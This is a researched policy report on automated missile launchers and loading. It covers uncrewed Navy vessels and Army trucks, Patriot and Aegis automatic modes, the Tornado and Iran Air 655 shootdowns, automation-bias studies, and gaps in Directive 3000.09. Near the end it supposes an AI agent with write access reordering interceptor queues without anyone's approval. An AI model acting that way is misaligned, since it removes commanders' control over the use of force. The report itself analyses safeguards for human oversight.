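The Navy at first planned much larger armed ships. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2025) describes a ship with 16 to 32 launch tubes and an expected cost of about $498 million for the first one. According to the report, "lightly manned" might be a more accurate term than "unmanned", because the early ships might carry a few sailors.

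In 2025 the Navy merged that plan with one for a smaller vessel. It cancelled the merged programme in March 2026 and invited companies to offer production-ready boats, according to Military Times' *US Navy launches new Golden Fleet-era USV program, terminates old one* (2026). The new boats must travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots and carry at least two 40-foot containers, according to Jamison's *Navy Advances 7 Medium USV Concepts to Prototype Evaluation Phase* (2026).

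After trials at sea, the US Navy chose Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies (Naval Today, *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels*, 2026). It plans to buy ten medium unmanned surface vessels from each company (Trevithick, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*, 2026). A month later, a medium drone boat was deploying for the first time (Seck, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, 2026).

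If each of the 30 vessels carried one four-cell container, they would have 120 launch cells in total, a quarter more than a single destroyer. It is unclear how many will carry missiles, because the containers can also hold drones or sensors. An enemy would have to find 30 vessels instead of one or two, but the Navy would have to get the right container onto each. A port might be able to swap a whole container faster than a crane can fill four cells, which would make a poor load-out easier to correct but could also make it easier to load the wrong container.

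Congress has worried mainly about the machinery. A law of December 2025 requires the propulsion and electrical systems of medium and large uncrewed vessels to run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance, but the requirement does not cover the launcher or the missiles. Another section of the law allowed the Navy to build the first version of the merged design only if it had no support systems for a crew, according to Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The Navy has since ended the programme named in that section. But if the new boats also lack crew support systems, the Navy couldn't easily put a few sailors aboard to look after the missiles.

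The order may not produce 30 working ships. The Navy has researched uncrewed systems for decades but has had limited success turning them into programmes, according to *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. GAO's auditors interviewed more than 200 officials and blamed changing leaders and shifting priorities, among other things. Since the start of 2025 the Navy has had three different plans for these vessels.

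### The Army's uncrewed trucks

In 2021 Army engineers fitted remote driving and firing kits to a HIMARS, a truck that launches rockets from a pod. Soldiers then used it to fire seven rockets at Fort Sill in Oklahoma. High Desert Warrior's *Soldier touchpoints guide successful autonomous launcher demo* (2021) quotes the project's manager, who said the aim was to prove that people could drive the vehicle, turn it to a heading and fire it, all remotely.

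By April 2024 the truck could do more of this itself. At Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, it drove from a hiding place to its firing point and turned as instructed, and a remote operator sent the fire commands (Defence Blog's *US Army showcases autonomous unmanned rocket launcher*). A person could also steer it remotely, or it could follow a set of waypoints or join a convoy. The team fired six practice rockets, three of them in quick succession.

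Another experimental launcher, DeepFires, which the Army developed with Oshkosh and other companies, took part in a 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, California. A small crew in a command vehicle directed the launcher and a robotic supply truck, both of which followed the command vehicle. DVIDS's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence*, the Army's own account, says the crew still made the tactical decisions. The crew can sit kilometres from the launcher. The exercise used one launcher, but the Army wants one command vehicle to control up to four, according to Spider's Web's *Jedna załoga, cztery wyrzutnie. Amerykanie robotyzują artylerię* (2026).

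| Task | Ranger | The Army's launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Steered itself for 97% of a long voyage | Remote driving, waypoints, or following a crewed vehicle |
| Taking up a firing position | Unclear | Automatic in 2024, on an operator's instructions |
| Reloading | Unclear | A robotic truck brings ammunition while people supervise |
| Finding the target | A source outside the ship | The crew or its headquarters, not the truck |
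| Ordering the launch | Unclear who, or from where | A remote operator |
| Losing contact | Unclear | Unclear |

The person who sends the launch command may not hold release authority. A crew in the command vehicle could be following an order from a headquarters much further back, as the crew of an ordinary rocket truck might.

The Army has a separate launcher for almost every missile and now wants to replace them with no more than three common designs. The first, a medium version, could carry Tomahawks, Patriot air-defence interceptors or artillery rockets, according to Defense Daily's *Official*. An artillery unit would then have to choose between loading weapons for attack and for defence, as navies already do with launch cells.

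Australia is a partner in CAML-Lite, the light version of the launcher, and the Army hopes to fire prototypes there during an exercise in mid-2027. The demonstration's objectives include fully autonomous reloading, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army targets CAML-Lite live fire at Talisman Sabre 2027*. No soldiers would operate or maintain the prototypes at that event. Soldiers ran the launcher in 2021 and 2024, and the engineers learned from their complaints, including one mechanic's concern about whether somebody had checked the oil.

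### If the link fails

A remote operator can order a launch only while the launcher can receive messages. According to DVIDS, the DeepFires command vehicle has several layers of communications to get orders through despite jamming. These backups make losing the link less likely, but the crew still need to know what the launcher will do if the link is lost.

Older military drones follow simple instructions when they lose contact, such as returning to a set location, as an Air Force colonel explained in Nextgov's *The Pentagon is already testing tomorrow’s AI-powered swarm drones, ships*. Such instructions can work for driving a launcher, but the safest rule for firing is to do nothing until a person is back in contact. An enemy could then keep the launcher from firing by jamming its communications.

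Adding launchers makes a crew more likely to reach at least one only if the links to them can fail separately. Suppose each link works 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that a crew can reach at least one of four launchers is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. If the links always fail together, for example because one jammer blocks all four, the chance is still 80%.

A commander could get around the jamming by authorising a launch in advance, to go ahead at a set time unless somebody cancels it. This keeps a human on the loop only while the link works. If the link fails, nobody can cancel, and the missile launches based on information that may be hours old.

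The link could also fail just after the crew send an order, leaving them unsure whether the missile has launched. If they resend the order, the launcher has to recognise it as a repeat, or it might fire a second missile.

Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said in 2024 that jamming was leading militaries to build AI-powered drones that can complete a mission without communications. Designers of launchers have the same reason to make them work without communications. A launcher that chose its own target after losing contact would be an autonomous weapon system under US policy, but one that only drives itself is not.

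Control can also pass between people during a mission. In the U.S. Army's 2025 supply experiment, operators in Rhode Island steered boats more than 5,000 miles away, then handed control to a harbourmaster in Hawaii. Someone in Arizona remotely drove the ground vehicle that was unloaded. A muddled handover might delay a cargo delivery, but if the vehicles carried missiles, two people might each think the other was responsible for stopping a launch.

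### What a crew can notice

The main reason to remove the crew is to keep them alive. Drones and radar can find a launcher soon after it fires, and reloading is also dangerous because it puts the launcher, its ammunition and several soldiers in one place. Removing the crew could also let the Army field more launchers with the same number of soldiers. In 2021 the Army expected three times the firepower with few extra people, but this was a design goal, not a test result.

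The crew removed from the launcher also helped check the weapon. They might have noticed that the wrong pod was on the truck, or that a pod was cracked or leaking. A remote crew must rely on records and sensors, which cover only the faults that somebody expected. The crew at Barksdale found the nuclear warheads in 2007 only by looking at the missiles.

Having a crew at the launcher doesn't guarantee that mistakes will be caught, though. Sailors on a destroyer can't see inside a closed canister, and soldiers who receive a set of coordinates may not know what is there. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab almost certainly came from crewed launchers. Crews are better at noticing problems near the launcher, such as smoke or a person standing too close. Cameras could do some of this if somebody watches them.

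A remote crew may also have less time to question each order. If four trucks must fire within the same two minutes, a crew in each truck would have two minutes to question one order, while a single remote crew handling the orders one after another would have 30 seconds for each. But the remote crew is under less physical threat and may have better information, so it might use those seconds well.

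A navy or army could keep one human check by requiring a person to inspect every load before the launcher leaves. This is practical at a pier or depot but harder when a robotic truck reloads the launcher in the field. Fully autonomous reloading would remove the last person who handles the ammunition.

Launchers without crews also need guarding. Physical and cybersecurity problems emerged in the 2021 trial. The Congressional Research Service lists miscalculation and escalation at sea among the issues for lawmakers. A rival might be more willing to board or sink a ship if nobody would die, and the US would have to decide how to respond to the loss of its missiles. GAO notes that uncrewed systems could let naval forces accept greater risk, so commanders may send these systems to places where such an encounter is more likely.

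### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the US military's adoption of uncrewed systems (MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer would lead it. Combatant commands normally direct operations, but this one would also have some of the powers of an armed service, such as control over people, money and purchasing. Each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

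A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders set these deadlines in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the forces and direct the services to create careers in robotics
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's proposed powers
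- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability

The Pentagon needs legislation to create a new combatant command. As of October, a Senate committee had approved a measure in the 2027 defence bill, but the bill was still pending and also needed House approval, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The Pentagon could therefore start much of the work without a new law, though Hegseth could delegate only powers he already has.

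A permanent command might provide the steady leadership that GAO found missing in the Navy. It could also set one rule for what every armed uncrewed vehicle does when it loses contact, and one standard for inspecting its load. Its mission, according to the memo, is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheaper ones. A headquarters judged on speed and cost may see an inspector at every reload as an expense to cut. It is also unclear whether the new command or the existing regional commands would have release authority over the launchers.

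## Aegis and Patriot: supervising automatic launch

In the Army's live-fire tests, a remote operator ordered each launch from the uncrewed trucks, but some crewed air-defence systems can do more on their own. Aegis, which controls the weapons on US cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile-defence system, can both find a target, classify it and prepare an interceptor. In some modes, they can also launch unless a person stops them. Both have been in service for decades, and crews using them have shot down two friendly jets and an airliner with some 290 people aboard.

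### Why air defence became automatic

According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the US military began automating air defence after Japan's kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and the threat of atomic air attack sped up the work. From the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE combined reports from radars around the United States into tracks of aircraft. It showed operators which defences could reach each target, and the operators ordered the attack.

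Designers automated launch because crews had little time to respond. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in about 83 seconds. If ten arrive together, an officer who considers them one by one has about eight seconds for each, and the interceptors need some of that time to reach their targets.

### Setting the conditions in advance

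The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as an automated system that covers the process "from detection to kill". Its radar can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time.

Crews decide in advance how much a combat system does by itself. They enter rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, says the rules are used "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". A rule might specify a target's speed, height and direction, and require that it has not identified itself as friendly. If a target met all the conditions, the system could alert the crew, prepare a missile for their approval or launch one.

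The Navy does not publish its rules. The best public account of a crew's settings is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which concerns the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes. Its section on combat-system doctrine is blank in the public version, but other passages show that one ship can use several modes at once. One of the cruiser's short-range defensive guns was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. To launch the long-range missiles, the captain turned a key, and a console operator confirmed the order aloud with an officer and pressed a button marked "firing authorize".

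A captain who switches on an automatic launch rule is deciding what to fire at before the targets appear, much as a load-out planner chooses weapons before a battle starts. The rule is safe only if it matches enemy weapons and nothing else in the sky.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait used criteria that a British jet also met. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

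On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just started to descend, at nearly 18,000 feet. The battery's crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. They sent a query by IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which aircraft automatically answer a coded signal, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

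The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its lack of response to identification signals. The classification criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the descending jet met these criteria. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed.

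The crew had little else to go on:

- A fault, probably in the power supply, had silenced the Tornado's IFF without warning its crew.
- The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
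- Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had spent little time on false alarms.

The summary describes the battery as "autonomous", meaning that the crew were working apart from their headquarters. It says the crew launched the missile, so they could apparently have refused. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, calls the operating protocol "largely automatic". Neither account specifies the exact operating mode. Even if the crew made the final decision, nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer.

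US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedure and was not negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, communications and IFF procedures.

Much less is public about the second shootdown, in which Patriot destroyed an American fighter. The Defense Science Board's summary implies that the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile, but it gives no timings or sequence of events, and the full report is classified. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the two shootdowns took place in March and April and killed three airmen.

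The board explained why trusting the system was a bad rule for this war. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If a system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights, but they were two of the 11 targets in the board's account.

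### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot incident, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz. Its crew had misread good radar data, whereas the Patriot crew had received bad information from their system.

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its main guns had jammed, and a hard turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the control room. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. An operator saw a brief IFF signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced a possible F-14. The operator's equipment was still set to query the area around the airport, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

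The ship's data tapes allowed investigators to compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew reported around the time of launch.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 12,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Only the airliner's assigned code | A code linked to Iranian F-14s |

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He used some of it well, holding off when the aircraft reached 20 miles, where he had planned to fire, because nobody had detected the radar signals that would help to confirm a fighter. When an officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. In the last half-minute or so before his decision, he heard that the aircraft was descending towards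 the ship. The air-defence officer who passed this on could have checked it on his console, but later said he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting it.

Medical officers who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that someone convinced an attack is under way may reject or misperceive data that doesn't fit. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but it is unclear whether they did so independently.

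Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it probably hadn't determined Rogers's decision, because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft approaching from a military airfield and ignoring his warnings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system. All three thought Rogers had acted reasonably given what he was told, though they were judging an officer of their own armed forces.

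Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The official record contradicts them. Crowe wrote that Aegis was never supposed to identify an aircraft's type. It recorded a climbing aircraft with a particular code, and people had to work out what that meant.

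The design of the displays made this harder. The large screens in front of the captain could not show a target's height as it changed. Crowe recommended finding a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest.

USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also tracked the aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and some of his crew took it for a regular passenger flight. The public record does not show that their views reached Rogers, although he had just taken tactical command of their ship.

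People made every important decision on Vincennes, including the decision to launch, so human control alone is not a safeguard. It can even remove a safeguard if a person's mistaken report replaces a correct reading on a screen.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can lead a person to act on wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Inquiries into accidents can't show how common either error is, because they start from cases that went wrong.

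In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as fully tested or still in training.

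People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's suggestions. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Harder pictures raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as fully tested raised it by 1.7. These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them, because changing an answer was sometimes right.

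The newer study by Kahn and colleagues does measure mistakes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The study compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

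The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, this should have happened in only about half of the trials with AI advice. With 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there would have been about 524 such trials in total, and the researchers counted 516. The count therefore seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it.

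The lower error rate among cadets is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. A difference in error rates remained after adjusting for practice scores.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A crew that responds the same way to assurances about testing would be vulnerable if the tests had missed a case such as a friendly jet with a broken IFF.

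No participant was in danger, and the AI was wrong about half the time, far more often than a system in service should be. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The experiment may therefore understate automation bias in a crew whose system has been right for months. It also couldn't test whether people miss threats that the machine fails to report.

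### What a supervisor needs

These cases suggest four conditions for effective supervision.

| Condition | Patriot battery, 2003 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | About one minute | 3 minutes 40 seconds, during a gun battle |
| Independent information | Almost none | On a nearby console and aboard USS Sides, but the decision-makers did not use it |
| Training for false alarms | Little, with an emphasis on trusting the system | Some practice in separating threats from other aircraft |
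| Authority to stop without penalty | The crew could hold fire, at the risk of their lives | The captain could hold fire, and did so at 20 miles |

A supervisor needs time to notice a problem, check it and stop the machine. If those steps take 10, 30 and 5 seconds, the supervisor needs 45 seconds, so a minute is enough for one target but not for two that appear together. The supervisor also has to be free of other work during that time, which was not the case on the Vincennes.

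The people checking need a second, independent source of information that could prove the first wrong, as they did at Minot. For the Patriot crew, that source could have been a link to headquarters or the second IFF code. The information also has to be easy to find, which is why Crowe wanted to change the displays.

Crews need to practise cases in which the machine is wrong and cases in which the first human report is wrong. Exercises that contain only real attacks teach them that firing is always right.

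A supervisor who can legally stop a launch may still feel unable to. After an Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the Navy told commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. As far as the public record shows, nobody reminded them as strongly about airliners. After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the defence secretary withdrew the only letter of censure, which had gone to the air-defence officer. Punishing crews for honest mistakes might only lead them to hide evidence. But if officers are protected from blame when they fire by mistake, they need the same protection when they hold fire for a good reason and turn out to be wrong.

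Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. Rogers had more than three times as much time as the Patriot crew, but nobody used it to check the aircraft's altitude.

### Would less automation cost more lives?

The strongest evidence for automatic defence comes from the same war as the Patriot shootdowns. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Slower crews might have let one through, and a single missile could have killed more people than the two shootdowns did.

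Whether it is better to fire or hold fire depends on what else the target might be. Let *p* be the probability that the target is a real threat. Suppose it is either a missile that would kill 10 soldiers or a friendly jet with two airmen aboard. Firing leads to fewer deaths on average if 10*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above about 17%. If the target is instead either an attacker that would kill 40 sailors on a ship or an airliner with 290 people aboard, the crew should fire only if *p* is above about 88%.

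The calculation assumes that every missile hits, and it counts only immediate deaths. Still, it shows why a rule of firing early may be defensible for a battery that faces missiles and military jets, but dangerous for one near a civilian air route.

A commander could use automatic launch during a mass attack and require human approval at quieter times. The Defense Science Board accepted that crews would need a largely automatic system under heavy missile attack, but it recommended more operator control because the 2003 war had few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Limiting automatic launch to ballistic missiles would not be enough to protect friendly aircraft, since Patriot apparently mistook a fighter for a ballistic missile.

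This approach will be hard to use if a mass attack comes while many friendly aircraft are in the air, because nobody could check every target. The board expected future wars to involve missile and air defence at the same time. The best protection would be work done beforehand, such as repairing IFF equipment, reserving safe routes for returning aircraft and narrowing the criteria to fit the local enemy. Narrower criteria might miss an unexpected type of missile, but repaired IFF equipment and safe routes would take no time away from the crew during an attack.

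The objection is therefore a convincing reason to keep some automation in missile defence, but it does much less to justify leaving a crew with generic criteria, no second IFF code and no view of the wider airspace.

### What carries over to loading

Several causes of the Tornado's loss were failures of preparation. The communications equipment had not arrived, and nobody had loaded the second set of IFF codes or adapted the criteria to Iraq. The crew had one minute to act, while the people responsible for those tasks probably had days or weeks.

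A planner who reviews a load-out or loading schedule also has time to check the facts by phoning the depot. The difficulty is paying attention, because each load plan looks like the last hundred. A Patriot crew have a stronger reason to stay alert, since a symbol on their screen may represent an imminent threat to their lives.

Suppose a planner reviews five computer-made plans a week and one in 500 contains a serious error. The planner will encounter such an error about once every two years. Approving everything would look like good judgement for most of that time, and the planner's superiors couldn't tell whether the reviews were working.

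A port could plant one realistic error a month in the plans, like the mislabelled sites suggested for testing Maven's reviewers. Before loading began, it would have to remove any planted error that reviewers had missed. Twelve tests a year would give a rough idea of how well reviewers were checking, and would give them practice at catching the computer's mistakes.

Stopping a crane usually does much less harm than holding fire on a missile. A port can therefore let any member of the loading team stop work over a suspected mistake, and should accept that some stops will be unnecessary. If supervisors count every lost hour against the person who called the stop, the crew may learn to keep quiet.

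## Rules on human control, and what they leave out

The main US rule on weapons like Aegis and Patriot is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. It governs what a weapon may do after someone activates it, and United Nations talks on autonomous weapons start from much the same definition. The directive mostly doesn't cover software that plans loads, reserves missiles or picks which ship will carry out a strike.

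### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still search for targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the missile. A Tomahawk that flies to a building an officer chose is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer relied heavily on software to choose the building.

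Both kinds of weapon must allow people "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define an appropriate level. US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates (Tan, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026). The phrase does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, said at the time that it aimed to ensure "a common understanding" of the directive (Breaking Defense, *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, 2023). Three years later, Tan still finds widespread confusion about the directive's terms.

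Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, along with the official in charge of research for the first and the official in charge of acquisition for the second. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment requires a new review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive these reviews.

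Four groups of weapons don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by jamming it

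These weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the Pentagon has to document why each one is exempt.

The second exemption applies to an Aegis ship in an automatic mode, and probably to a Patriot battery guarding a base. The exemption depends on what the system is meant to attack, so a battery meant to stop missiles could remain exempt even if it might mistake a crewed jet for a missile.

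The third exemption could cover the Navy's new uncrewed boats if they carry interceptors to protect themselves. To qualify, a boat's design must let an operator stop an engagement, but the operator can't do so once jamming cuts the link. The directive requires a weapon to stop or request more input if it can't stay within the time and area that its commander intended. It doesn't specify what a launcher should do if it loses its link while still within those limits.

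Gubrud (2015) objected that the 2012 version allowed any weapon that the Pentagon could classify as semi-autonomous, including weapons meant to kill people. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through one as of 2019. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or the exemptions covered every proposal, or the reviews were secret.

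### The seven steps under the directive

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The table shows how the directive applies to the steps from magazine to launch, with a planned Tomahawk strike as the example for all but the last.

| Step | Example of automation | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Software moves missiles from one ocean's stocks to another's | No, because the software is not a weapon system |
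| Load-out | An optimiser picks 36 Tomahawks and 60 interceptors | No, for the same reason |
| Physical loading | A robotic truck brings new missiles to a launcher | Probably not, because the truck can't fire anything |
| Assignment of a task | A program picks the ship that will strike a target an officer chose | Probably not, if the program is separate from the weapon |
| Loading of mission data | Software plots the missile's route to that target | Perhaps, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, with no senior review |
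| Readying | The launcher powers up the missile by itself | Perhaps, on the same terms |
| Release | A ship's system selects an incoming missile and fires an interceptor | Yes, with senior review unless an exemption applies |

In air defence, the directive covers earlier steps before launch, because a system like Aegis assigns an interceptor and supplies its data within the same minute. For a planned strike, these steps may take place in different programs over several days. The directive therefore covers air defence better than planned strikes, although people have more time to intervene in a planned strike.

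The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary. If the Pentagon read the term broadly enough to include a load-planning program, the program would need realistic testing and an interface that its users could understand, and both would be useful. It still wouldn't need senior review, because an operator would select each target, so the whole system would count as semi-autonomous. An agent that moves one ship ahead of another in the queue for interceptors wouldn't need senior review either, even if it had write access.

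The meaning of "select" is also unclear. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether it means choosing a target or merely detecting one. The 2023 text defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Under the directive, the people who approved the school at Minab as a target would count as having selected it, even though an old record had already identified it for them.

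In an example from Tan, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. A similar problem could arise with any weapon that launches long after someone approves its target.

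Other rules do apply to the earlier steps. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked why the directive leaves out cyber systems, Horowitz answered that other policies govern them. The Pentagon could say the same about logistics software. Its 2020 ethical principles for AI call for well-defined uses, auditable methods and the ability to switch a system off. But the principles don't name anyone who must approve a change to a load-out, so a base could follow them and still let an agent rearrange the queue without anyone's approval.

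### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing the change. It has not released the document, though it is not classified. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carries the account.

A new chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating each action. It predicts that the forces will move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

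An AI system could initiate many targeting actions well before a shot, such as searching for new satellite images, adding a site to a target list or requesting that a ship prepare a missile. If the doctrine's prediction comes true, the directive would require a senior review for some systems that initiate the shot, but might not require one for systems that initiate only these earlier actions.

The doctrine also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes. An appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that AI supports, but doesn't supply them.

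A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years and drew on exercises, wargames and forecasts. It is unclear whether the revision reflects lessons from the Iran war. Another Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That statement fits the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future. But how much it covers depends on which decisions count as critical, and a staff officer might not count reserving interceptors as one.

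Doctrine describes how forces should work but doesn't approve particular weapons. A launcher that chose its own targets would still have to meet the directive's requirements, whatever the new chapter predicts. Software for the earlier steps doesn't have to pass a comparable review, so the doctrine may affect it sooner.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11*. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure that the AI systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

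The deadline was 3 September. Public sources do not make clear whether the Pentagon met it or what any update contains. The Pentagon could have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

The missing text matters for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command because combatant commanders must follow the directive when they use autonomous weapons. The command's approved mission, which Vincent quotes, covers scalable and cost-effective uncrewed forces but doesn't mention human judgement. The directive would therefore be one of the main places to look for a limit on what those forces do by themselves.

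The 2023 text of the existing directive requires developers to test whether the AI in a weapon is robust and whether they can quickly reprogram it with new data. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore overstates its case when it says the directive doesn't cover the use and testing of AI. But the requirements apply only to AI inside weapons, so they wouldn't cover an AI agent that advises a port.

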